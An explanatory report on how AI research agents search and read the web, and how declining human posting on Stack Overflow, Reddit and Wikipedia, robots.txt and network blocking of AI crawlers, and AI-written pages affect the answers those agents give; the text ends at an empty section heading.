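# How AI research agents are affected as the open web shrinks, closes and fills with AI-written text

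## How a research agent reads the web

An AI research agent is a system that answers a question by searching the web, opening pages and writing an answer with citations. Such agents run inside consumer assistants like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and developers can build their own from similar parts. Each agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. The software around the model lets it search and read. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's actions to three: send a query to a search engine, fetch the page at a given address, and stop. The agent alternates between searching and fetching until it stops, and then it writes the answer.

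An answer can draw on stored knowledge or on retrieval. Stored knowledge is what a model can say from its training alone. It stops at the date the training data end, and the model cannot look up where it learned a fact. Retrieval means finding documents and giving the model their text while it answers. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, Claude searches when a question depends on recent or changing information and answers directly on settled matters such as established facts, mathematics or programming concepts. Developers can instruct the model to search more or less readily.

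The rest of this section uses an invented example. A user asks why the town of Aldermere closed its public swimming pool in March 2026. The best source is a report in the town's weekly newspaper, whose reporter attended the council meeting, read the engineer's survey and wrote that corrosion had weakened the steel holding up the roof. The council's website has only the line "closed for maintenance". The event is recent and local, so stored knowledge is of little use and the agent has to search.

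### From the question to the answer

The agent first turns the question into queries. Anthropic says one to three searches are typical for a single fact, and ten or more for research that compares several things. Logs from a research search service show similar numbers. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to the service between June and December 2025. Fact-finding sessions of two to ten queries averaged about four queries, each requesting about eight documents. That would put about thirty results in the pool, with repeats where queries are similar.

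A badly worded query can miss the answer. If the newspaper calls the building a leisure centre, a search for "Aldermere pool closed" may not find the report. Early results also seem to influence later queries. In the sessions that Ning and colleagues studied, an average of 54% of the terms that agents added to a query had already appeared in text returned by the search service. This overlap does not prove that the agents took the terms from that text, but a page that gives the wrong cause for the closure could plausibly lead an agent to focus the rest of its search on that cause.

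The search engine then matches the query against an index, a large database of pages that a crawler collected beforehand. Google divides this work into crawling, indexing and serving results, and notes that some pages drop out at each stage. No central register of web pages exists, so crawlers must keep looking for new ones, and they may not have reached last week's newspaper yet. The search engine returns a ranked list, usually with a title, an address and a short extract (a snippet) for each page. Ranking matters as much as inclusion, because an agent that requests eight results won't receive a report ranked eleventh. Developers can also narrow the list. OpenAI, for example, lets them limit a search to up to 100 named domains, or exclude up to 100.

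The agent picks promising pages from the list, and a fetcher, a program that opens pages to answer a user's question, requests them from the sites' servers. A request can fail because the page is gone, or because the server refuses automated visitors or presents a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned. A page missing from the index is therefore usually out of reach, even when its site is open to everyone.

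The fetcher may also deliver an older copy of a page. Anthropic keeps fetched pages in a cache, a temporary store, and warns that the text may lag behind the live version. OpenAI lets developers switch off live access, limiting the model to cached or indexed material. If the Aldermere paper corrects its report on Tuesday, an agent could still be reading Monday's text on Wednesday. This is partly why *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a browser, a proxy that rewrites pages and a shared cache combined.

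Next, software converts the page, which is laid out for human readers, into the plain text the model needs. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, the company's fetch tool accepted only text and PDF files, did not support pages that a browser assembles by running JavaScript, and cut off documents longer than a limit set by the developer. An unsupported file produces an error message that the model can react to, but text that a script would have added may simply be missing. If the conversion drops the byline or date, the model also loses the clearest evidence of provenance, meaning the record of who or what produced a text, when, and from which earlier sources.

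An agent can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes up about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. OpenAI limits the context for web search to 128,000 tokens, even for models that can take in more, so one long paper could nearly fill it. Some newer tools let the model write a small program that filters the text before the model reads it. This can save space, but the model can't read the text that the filter removes.

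An agent's answer may not use relevant text even when that text reaches the model. Yu and colleagues list several ways this happens. An agent may overlook evidence it has retrieved, rely on snippets without opening the page, or stop searching before it has enough. It may rely on one prominent source and ignore another that contradicts it. It may also fill gaps in the evidence from stored knowledge. An agent that had found only the council's notice might add that pools of this age often close over heating costs, and a reader could easily mistake this general remark for a fact about Aldermere.

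Some systems put further stages between the page and the answer. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which a coordinating agent hands out search tasks, reader agents extract passages, an aggregator combines the passages into short reports, and a writer agent composes the final text from those reports. The writer agent therefore depends on what the other agents kept. If a reader agent shortens "the engineer suspects corrosion" to "corrosion", the doubt will be missing from the reports the writer agent uses.

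The citations in a finished answer show only some of the pages the agent consulted. OpenAI separately lists every address the model consulted, and this list is often longer than the list of citations. Anthropic includes up to 150 characters of the cited text with each web search citation, which is enough to check a sentence against its source. Neither company's record can show a page that the agent needed but never found.

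### Crawlers for training, crawlers for search, and fetchers

AI companies use automated programs to gather training data from websites, build search indexes, and open pages in response to users' requests. Crawlers collect many pages for the first two purposes, while fetchers open single pages on demand. The names in the table come from *Bot reference*, a list published by Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Perplexity is an AI search company.

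| Company | Gathers training data | Builds a search index | Opens pages for a user's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

A site's owner can name individual programs in robots.txt, a file that states which pages automated visitors may read. The file is only a request, so an owner who wants to block a program has to configure the server to refuse it. Researchers still count the file's rules to estimate how far the web has closed.

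The effect of a robots.txt block depends on which program it names. Disallowing GPTBot signals that OpenAI should not train on the site's content, but does not affect search. Disallowing OAI-SearchBot keeps the site out of ChatGPT's search answers, though it may still appear as a navigational link, and the change takes about a day to take effect. OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates the visit. Anthropic makes no such exception for Claude-User, so a site that disallows it prevents Anthropic's system from retrieving its pages in response to a user's question.

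A newspaper that is "closed to AI" may bar some programs and allow others. If the Aldermere paper bars only training crawlers, future models may know less about the town, but an agent can still find and quote this week's report. If it bars search crawlers, the report can disappear from search results even though a fetcher would be allowed to open it. If it bars only fetchers, the agent may see a headline and a snippet but not the article. A count of sites that refuse training crawlers is therefore weak evidence about what research agents can read, unless it also covers search crawlers and fetchers.

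### Three changes in what there is to read

Three changes to the web could alter an agent's answers, even if the agent stayed the same.

People may post fewer answers in forums, edit fewer encyclopedia articles or report on fewer council meetings, so that some facts never enter the public record. If the Aldermere paper had closed a year earlier, no reporter would have attended the meeting, and the only page on the subject would be the council's notice. The agent's best answer would then be "closed for maintenance", which is true but barely informative. A careful agent would add that it found no account of the cause. This is a small data void, a question on which so few good pages exist or can be reached that poor ones fill the results.

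The agent may also be able to reach less of what has been published. In this case the newspaper has run the report and residents can read it, but the newspaper has barred AI search crawlers, put the text behind a paywall, or set its server to refuse the agent's fetcher. The agent might again find only the notice, or it might find a second-hand version, such as a regional site's summary that mentions "safety concerns", and base its answer on that. To someone who sees only the answer, this can look exactly like the case in which nobody wrote the report. A licence or a changed setting can restore access to a closed page, but neither helps if the report was never written.

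More of the pages an agent can reach may be AI-written, meaning that a language model generated or substantially rewrote the text. In the pool example, the newspaper report could still be online and open to all, but several websites could have used a language model to produce pages about the closure. One wrongly attributes it to budget cuts, a common reason for closing pools, and the others reword that page. The agent then retrieves one page that gives corrosion as the cause and five that give budget cuts. The five are not independent sources, because their error has a common origin, but their text may not show this. The agent may report budget cuts as the cause, with several citations, or present the cause as disputed when it is not.

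AI-written text can be accurate. If those sites had paraphrased the newspaper faithfully, the answer would have been right, and the only problem would have been citations that led readers to copies instead of the reporter's first-hand account. A study that measures whether pages are AI-written therefore doesn't measure whether they are accurate.

The changes also interact, which makes them harder to measure. Suppose agents can reach ten pages on a subject, eight written by people and two by AI, so the AI-written share is 20%. If five of the eight human authors close their pages to agents, two of the remaining five pages are AI-written, and the share doubles to 40%. Someone who surveyed only the pages open to agents would see this rise and could wrongly conclude that more AI text had been published.

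### How this differs from model collapse

A better-known worry about AI-written text is its effect on training. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models get progressively worse because their training data include the output of earlier models. This damages the model itself, so it would show even in answers given without any search.

When an agent searches the web, its model stays fixed but the pages it reads change. The same agent could answer the Aldermere question correctly in April and wrongly in September because different pages ranked highest in the search results. A developer can filter AI-written text out of a training set or go back to an older one, but the finished model will still retrieve such text when it searches. If a search engine drops a bad page from its index and cached copies expire, the agent's next answer can improve without retraining.

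The two processes can feed each other, since an agent's published answer may become a page that other agents read and later models train on. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) calls the reading half of this loop epistemic recursion, in which agents read AI-written text and produce more of it, and the web's content drifts further from what people have observed. The paper cites model collapse as empirical support, but this evidence is indirect. Model collapse experiments change the model through training, so they cannot show how an unchanged model copes with worse pages. Testing that requires holding the model constant and varying what it reads.

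## Are people writing less? Studies before and after ChatGPT

When a programmer takes a problem to a chatbot instead of a public forum, the answer stays in a private conversation, where other people and AI agents can't find it. Researchers have compared how much people contributed to public sites before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The three sites that matter most here have fared very differently from one another: Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer technical questions; Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums on many subjects; and Wikipedia.

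### Stack Overflow's question counts

Stack Overflow now gets less than 1% as many new questions per month as it did at its peak. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade news site, took monthly totals from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying Stack Overflow's database. Users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives later figures from the same tool: 1,019 in August, 969 in September, and 808 in October up to the 24th.

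Monthly totals are inexact because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so a month's count can shrink after the month has ended. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so the real fall since 2014 is probably steeper than the counts show. Deletion may also explain why Cornelißen has only 1,175 questions for July. It cannot explain the difference for June, for which Cornelißen has 1,705 questions and PPC Land, counting earlier, had 1,076. PPC Land reported a 34% rise from June to July, the first sizeable one in months, while Cornelißen's figures show a 31% fall. A few hundred questions matter little beside a loss of 200,000, but the discrepancies make these counts too unreliable to date the end of the decline.

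The decline began well before ChatGPT. The number of questions asked each year peaked at 2.18 million in 2016 and fell 39% to 1.34 million by 2022. It then fell another 92% to 109,000 by 2025. Many users blame the early decline on the site's treatment of newcomers. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. Unfriendly moderation could well cause a slow loss of users, but it is a poor explanation for the sudden acceleration after 2022, because users had complained about it for years while the site still received more than a million questions annually.

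These counts also leave out reading, as Stack Overflow pointed out in a blog post of 29 October 2026, which the technology site Slashdot reprinted in *Stack Overflow* (2026). The company's archive holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. In its latest survey, 64% of developers said they visited the site less often for simple questions, but the company argued that its critics were confusing a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge.

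That argument is sound for an agent with a question about older software, since the archive is as useful as it was in 2022. It is weaker for anything that has changed since. An error message that first appeared in 2026 may have no thread at all. An old thread may recommend a method that no longer works, and as people stop visiting, someone is less likely to add a warning for the next reader. Private chats don't produce public warnings either. Cornelißen gives the example of a note that a solution fails from version 3 onwards.

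### Separating ChatGPT from other causes

Comparing posts on a single site before and after ChatGPT's release cannot separate its effect from the effects of other changes in the same months. Economists often address this with difference-in-differences, which adds a comparison group that the event should have barely affected. Suppose posts fall from 100 to 70 on a programming site and from 100 to 90 on a comparison site. The first site lost 20 more posts than the second, and the method attributes that difference to the event. This is right only if the two sites would have followed parallel trends without the event. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but they can't observe whether the trends would have stayed parallel without it.

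*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) provides the best-known estimate for Stack Overflow. It compares weekly posts there with those on four other sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. ChatGPT was not officially available to users of the other two, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault. By the end of April 2023, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the comparison sites. The relative decline averaged 15% over the first six months after ChatGPT's release.

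Both figures combine questions and answers. Questions alone fell by 10% on average, and the statistical evidence for that fall was weaker. Later writers sometimes miss this distinction. For example, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes the 25% as a fall in questions.

The comparison group accounts for shocks that hit all five sites, such as holidays, but not for anything that affected Stack Overflow alone, as Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. If the site had tightened its rules in December 2022, or a rival forum had drawn its users away, the method would have counted the loss as an effect of ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% a lower bound because some people in Russia, China and the mathematics forums used ChatGPT too, which would make the gap between the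 sites too small. But a separate cause of decline at Stack Overflow would make the estimate too high.

Even so, the timing suggests that ChatGPT contributed to the decline. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 7,000 a year from 2016 to 2022, then by about 20,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' result also held when they allowed each site its own long-run trend. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics with the same topics in the same months a year earlier. It also found a marked fall in questions, and estimated that the site had lost about 12% of its daily visitors.

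The 25% estimate only covers the period up to May 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stopped there because the comparison sites were becoming less useful, as capable models had become available in Russia and China and were getting better at mathematics. Simply extending the method to 2026 therefore wouldn't show how much of the later collapse is due to AI. Some of the collapse is probably self-reinforcing, because a site with few visitors offers slower answers and a smaller audience, which gives people another reason to go elsewhere.

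### Which questions disappeared, and who stopped answering

The loss would matter less to agents if the archive already answered most of the missing questions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, looked at which kinds of questions had disappeared. They sampled 30 questions a day about the programming language Python from November 2020 to November 2025, 54,600 in all, and had a language model classify them as basic, intermediate or advanced. They checked the model's labels against 124 questions on which four human annotators had agreed.

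Before ChatGPT's release, about 33% of questions were basic and about 15% were advanced. Three years after it, 7% were basic and 54% were advanced. Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists while easy knowledge declines.

Shares alone cannot support that conclusion. If the advanced share rises from 15% to 54%, the number of advanced questions stays level only when the total falls by 72%. Any larger fall means fewer of them. Han and colleagues themselves estimate that question volume across 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend by the end of their study. The table applies their shares first to that estimate and then to the site's monthly totals, using Cornelißen's counts of 109,120 questions for November 2022 and 4,166 for December 2025. (PPC Land has a lower figure for the second month, which would make the losses larger.)

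| Difficulty | Per 100 questions expected on the old trend | Remaining after an 80% fall | Change | Questions in November 2022 | Questions in December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33 | 1.3 | −96% | 36,500 | 280 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 53 | 7.0 | −87% | 58,200 | 1,460 | −97% |
| Advanced | 15 | 10.8 | −28% | 16,400 | 2,240 | −86% |

The results are approximate because the published shares do not add up to exactly 100, and the calculation applies Python's shares to other languages, whose questions Han and colleagues did not sort by difficulty. But both versions show fewer advanced questions. The 28% figure better reflects the change after ChatGPT because it accounts for the decline already under way. The 86% figure is closer to what an agent would encounter when searching for a recent discussion of a hard problem.

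It is also unclear how much harder the remaining questions are. Han and colleagues also counted the branches and loops in the code that people include with their questions. Across 13 languages, this count rose by only about 5% relative to its earlier trend, while the share of questions labelled advanced more than tripled. Perhaps many questions are now labelled advanced because they involve unfamiliar tools, even though their code is no more intricate than before.

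They also found that the fall in easy questions was concentrated in subjects users had already discussed at length. This softens the loss, because an agent with a common beginner's question can usually find an old answer. But no archive yet covers basic questions about new software, and the beginners who would once have asked them in public can now ask a chatbot. An agent then depends on the official documentation, which may not mention the mistakes users make. A data void can form this way in a field that once had an unusually good public record.

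The evidence is mixed on who stopped writing answers, which agents need even more than questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by only 8% relative to the comparison sites, while posts by people with some experience fell by more than a fifth and those by experts by about 15%. Among experienced users and experts, answers fell more than questions. Burtch and colleagues found instead that users with newer accounts were the most likely to leave. They measured experience by account age and compared the site with its own past, which may explain some of the disagreement. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes work by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, who followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that high-reputation users withdrew at an accelerating rate.

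Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, sorted users by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT. Afterwards, people who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers, while those who had mainly asked questions asked less but, on average, answered more.

That second average can mislead because many habitual askers stopped answering. Kim and colleagues counted 7,308 who answered at least one question in the year before the release, but only 3,413 in the year after. Most of those who stopped had written few answers, so the average rose among those who stayed. Some would have stopped anyway, since Kim and colleagues selected people who had been active in the first year. The askers' answers also became more similar to what OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model produced for the same questions, and the people who posted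 those questions accepted a smaller share of them. Similar wording does not prove that someone pasted in a chatbot's reply, but it suggests that a count of answers may overstate how much first-hand knowledge people are still adding.

### Reddit and the problem of drift

Ibrahim and Zaki looked for the same decline on Reddit and did not find it. They chose 26 communities where a fact, a procedure or a diagnosis can settle most questions, including forums for legal advice, personal finance and technical support. If people were taking such questions to ChatGPT, these communities should have shrunk. For comparison, they chose 90 hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants, where people mostly post projects and photographs that a chatbot cannot replace. They compared the period from December 2021 through May 2022 with the same months a year later, which keeps seasonal swings out of the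 result.

Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%. This range includes zero, so the study does not show that ChatGPT increased posting, but it does rule out a decline anywhere near the one on Stack Overflow.

Ibrahim and Zaki also tested the method by repeating the whole comparison at 66 earlier "placebo dates", each time pretending that ChatGPT had just come out. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so the effect should be zero each time. Any other result shows that the groups were already growing or shrinking at different rates. For the advice communities, the 66 results averaged close to zero, which is good evidence that hobby communities are a fair comparison.

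The change was larger in six communities for casual curiosity, including one where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. After ChatGPT's release, they lost 18.3% of their posts relative to the hobby communities. A difference that large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tries. But at the placebo dates these communities were already losing about 18% a year, and had been for at least five years. The release made no detectable difference to that rate. The earlier decline may have happened because search engines had become better at answering simple questions directly. Chatbots can answer such questions too, so a researcher who had looked only at the months around November 2022 would have credited ChatGPT with the decline.

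This kind of drift could explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study by Gao and Hahn that compared 17 Reddit advice communities with themselves a year earlier and found an 8.3% decline. A community that was already shrinking by about 8% a year would show the same decline even if ChatGPT had no effect. Burtch and colleagues also used the previous year as their comparison, so the same doubt applies to the size of their estimate for Stack Overflow.

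I would not extend the doubt to the direction of the Stack Overflow result.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that in the weeks before ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was changing in much the same way as on its comparison sites. The later losses are far larger than any drift Ibrahim and Zaki measured on Reddit.

The Reddit study has limits too. Before looking at the outcome, Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that their design would detect a real decline of about 14% four times out of five. It could easily have missed a smaller decline, such as 8%. The study still rules out declines above 3.4% because that figure was calculated afterward from the data, which gave an estimate above zero with a narrower margin of error than planned.

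The 3.4% limit also assumes that the advice and hobby communities would have followed the same trend that year without ChatGPT. At individual placebo dates, when ChatGPT could not have had an effect, results for the advice communities ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%. Using the spread of those results instead of the study's own margin of error raises the limit from 3.4% to about 7%. This is only a rough check, because the placebo periods overlap and Ibrahim and Zaki warn against using their spread as a formal margin. It still rules out a fall of 25%, but a fall of a few percent remains possible.

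Totals could also have stayed steady because AI-written posts replaced human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran a detector on 274,411 posts and estimated that the AI-written share had grown by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. That difference would have had to be about 5 points to mask even the 8.3% decline. The test measures only the difference between the two groups, so it would miss AI-written text that spread equally through both. The researchers found no extra growth in the AI-written share of comments, where the answers are, but their detectors could not recognise replies from two of the four models they tried.

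The main comparison ends six months after ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people used it. A second comparison runs to late 2025 and shows posts in the advice communities up by 24% relative to the hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki do not attribute that rise to ChatGPT, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and began showing AI summaries in its search results that May, and either could have changed how many people reached the site. A large decline in the later years would be hard to reconcile with these numbers, but no estimate for those years separates ChatGPT's effect from other changes.

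Burtch and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with Reddit communities on the same programming topics and found no decline in the Reddit communities, so subject matter alone does not explain the difference. They suggest that people go to Reddit partly for company, and that a chatbot is a better substitute for technical answers than for company. Stack Overflow's strict rules may also push people with borderline questions towards a chatbot. Some public discussion of programming survives on Reddit, and an agent can use it if Reddit gives it access.

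### Wikipedia's readers and its editors

Very few people who read a Wikipedia article ever edit one, so readers and editors should be counted separately. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. According to PPC Land, total visits rose over the same period because crawler visits increased by more than human visits fell.

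The 8% is a loss of readers, and it does not show that anyone wrote less. Some of those people may still be reading Wikipedia's text at second hand: when an agent fetches an article and summarises it, the site records a visit from a machine. Fewer human visits could reduce editing later, because editors usually start out as readers, but a page-view count cannot show whether this has happened. (Lost visits also cost publishers money, which gives some of them a reason to shut crawlers out.)

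ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia editing appears modest and uneven. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Lyu and colleagues, found limited effects on contributions. Kim and colleagues cite research in which views and edits fell more for articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject. Similarly, questions on Stack Overflow fell most in the subjects that chatbots knew best.

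However, comparing groups of articles doesn't show how much editing changed across the whole site. If edits fell by 5% on articles that resemble ChatGPT's output and rose by 2% on the rest, a study could correctly report a greater decline in the first group, even though the encyclopedia as a whole might have lost hardly any editing. Edit counts are also a crude measure, because correcting a comma counts the same as adding the findings of a new report, and only the latter gives an agent something new to cite.

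### Could the decline feed itself?

The studies so far measure what people posted, so they cannot show whether a decline would level off or continue. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built an economic model of that question in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also co-wrote Lyu and colleagues' Wikipedia paper.

The model divides knowledge into general knowledge, a stock that a whole community shares, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a plain-language summary, uses investing as an example. An investor needs to know how stocks differ from government bonds, which is general knowledge, and how soon they will need the money, which is context-specific. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the two as complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is more of the other.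 Precise advice about your savings is of little use if neither you nor anyone you can ask understands what a bond is.

In the model, people also produce both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who works through a problem solves it and may leave behind a public answer. The programmer gets the whole benefit of the solution but only a small part of the benefit of the public answer, so even without AI, people put in less effort than would be best for everyone. An AI agent then gives the programmer a good solution for almost no effort, but in the model it adds nothing to the shared stock of knowledge.

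Kallel and El Louadi reduce the dynamics to one line, a simplification of the full model:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is this year's stock of general knowledge, G′ is next year's, and δ is the share that goes out of date each year. The average effort people make is e, and λ is how much of that effort ends up as public knowledge. The stock stops changing when new contributions replace what is lost, at G = λe/δ. If a tenth of the stock goes out of date each year and people add 8 units annually, the stock settles at 80. If AI leads them to halve their effort, they add 4 units annually and the stock settles at 40.

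In that case, the stock would fall and then level off. Collapse requires a further assumption, that the two kinds of knowledge are complements. When the shared stock is small, a person's own effort achieves less, so people make less of it. At a stock of 40 they may add only 3 units, which pulls the stock towards 30, where they add even fewer. Below some threshold, the decline continues until almost no general knowledge is left. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this can happen even while the personal advice remains good. In Kallel and El Louadi's version, the advice gets worse as well, because the AI draws on the same stock as everyone else.

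This outcome requires the AI's advice to be accurate enough and people to cut their effort sharply in response. If professional habit, curiosity or an employer's rules keep them working things out and sharing the results, the stock of shared knowledge survives. In the model, making AI more accurate beyond some point can also leave society worse off, and Acemoglu and colleagues see this as a reason to regulate how precise its advice may be. A less drastic remedy is to get better at pooling what people know, which always helps in the model.

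Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured how far people cut their effort as AI improves, even though their result depends on it. The posting studies offer only hints. Programmers on Stack Overflow cut their public contributions drastically, while people seeking advice on Reddit apparently did not, so a single figure for all of society is unlikely to be right. Posting is also an imperfect measure of effort, because someone who stops posting may be solving harder problems at work and recording the results in a company's internal wiki. In that case human knowledge would not have shrunk, but a research agent limited to the open web could not tell.

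In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical, choose their level of effort once and never overlap. Real communities have older members who pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the model's central results. On Stack Overflow, the nearest equivalent is the people who habitually answer questions. Kim and colleagues found them answering less, so their presence may slow a decline without preventing it.

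The most serious objection, which Kallel and El Louadi also raise, is that the model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge, when agents can publish what they work out. Stack Overflow has begun testing a service on which agents share solutions and verify one another's. This could plausibly work in programming, because an agent can run code and check whether it does what it should. If enough tested solutions are made public, they would replenish the stock of public knowledge and break the loop. The assumption is safer for facts that somebody has to go and find out. In the Aldermere example, an agent could keep summarising the newspaper's report on the swimming pool without adding to what anyone knows about the roof. The model may therefore fit local reporting better than programming, even though most of the evidence for it comes from programming.

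## Which sites shut AI crawlers out? Counts of access rules

Even where people keep publishing, a site's owner can forbid AI companies' programs to read the result. Most research on these decisions counts the rules in robots.txt files, because anyone can download and compare them. But robots.txt is the weakest of several barriers.

### Robots.txt, terms of service, blocking and paywalls

Site owners have used robots.txt since 1994. The file contains groups of rules, and each group starts with the name of the crawler it applies to. The example below bars OpenAI's training crawler and admits its search crawler. A slash on its own means the whole site.

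```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

Crawlers that the file does not name may read everything unless the owner restricts them with a group of rules headed by an asterisk, which applies to every crawler without a group of its own. Owners cannot use the file to check who is visiting, and some programs have ignored the rules or hidden their identity.

Site owners often forbid scraping (automated copying) in their terms of service but do not block it in robots.txt. The terms may support a lawsuit, but crawlers have no standard way to read them. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined the sites behind a large set of image links that developers use for training. Within the 50 most common domains, 60% of the images came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. Where those sites had a robots.txt rule for all crawlers, the rule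 closed the whole site for only 3.9% of the images. The sites were far stricter towards AI crawlers that they named. Where they had a rule for GPTBot, it barred the crawler completely for 93% of the images.

Blocking at the network does not depend on the visitor's cooperation. The site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, refuses requests that seem to come from unwanted programs. It can recognize these programs by the name they give or the internet address they use. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes a local newsroom in the San Francisco Bay Area that turned to blocking because bots disregarded its robots.txt.

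Some site owners will get such a block by default. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare. For sites joining from 15 September 2026, the company planned to block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertising unless the owner opted out.

A login or paywall is stronger still, because the server can withhold the text from anyone without an account. A workshop report from the IAB, a committee that oversees internet standards, classes paywalls as active measures, while it classes robots.txt and terms of service as declarations. Paywalls keep out people as well as programs, so a site that uses them loses readers. Most counts also miss paywalls, because a newspaper can allow every crawler in its robots.txt and still send only the first paragraph of each article.

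### What the counts show

The best-known early count is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), in which Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains whose text went into three training collections. According to Chowdhury's summary, robots.txt rules against AI crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the text in the collections and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains. Terms of service restricted 45% of the text in one collection and often contradicted the site's robots.txt.

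That audit is now out of date, and it gave more weight to sites that had supplied more training text. Later counts treat every site equally. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) uses robots.txt files collected from the million most visited sites in September 2025. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compares reputable news sites with misinformation sites up to May 2025. The most recent count, AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026), covers the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November 2026.

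| Source and date | Sites | Share barring GPTBot (training) | Share barring an OpenAI search crawler or fetcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | Top million | 10.6% | 6.5% (ChatGPT-User) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | Top thousand | 25.2% | – |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | 3,668 news outlets | 34.2% | – |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, May 2025 | Reputable news sites | 52.5% | 45.3% (ChatGPT-User) |
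| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, May 2025 | Misinformation sites | 4.8% | under 5% (ChatGPT-User) |
| AnswerIndex, November 2026 | Top 10,000 | 16.8% | 6.7% (OAI-SearchBot) |

Most popular sites bar none of these programs. In the November 2026 count, between 14.3% and 17.8% of sites barred each training crawler, but no more than 9.8% barred any search crawler or fetcher. Using the GPTBot figure to estimate the share of sites closed to ChatGPT's search would overstate it by a factor of two and a half.

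By May 2025, reputable news sites, by contrast, barred OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, almost as often as its training crawler, GPTBot. For these sites, a count of rules against training crawlers is therefore also a fair guide to their publishers' stated wishes about research agents.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4.0% of the top million sites barred even Google's ordinary search crawler, so a good part of the 10.6% probably comes from sites that bar crawlers in general rather than AI crawlers in particular. Rates also vary by subject. More than 14% of entertainment and news sites barred GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shopping sites.

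The share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose fastest in the months after OpenAI announced GPTBot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that it went from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, then rose more slowly to nearly 60% in May 2025. The trend since then across the wider web is less clear. In 2025, 13.4% of the top 100,000 sites and 25.2% of the top thousand barred GPTBot, and the 2026 figure for the top 10,000 lies between them. That gives no sign of a large increase, but the 2025 and 2026 counts use different popularity lists and would not reveal a modest one.

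### Why the counts differ

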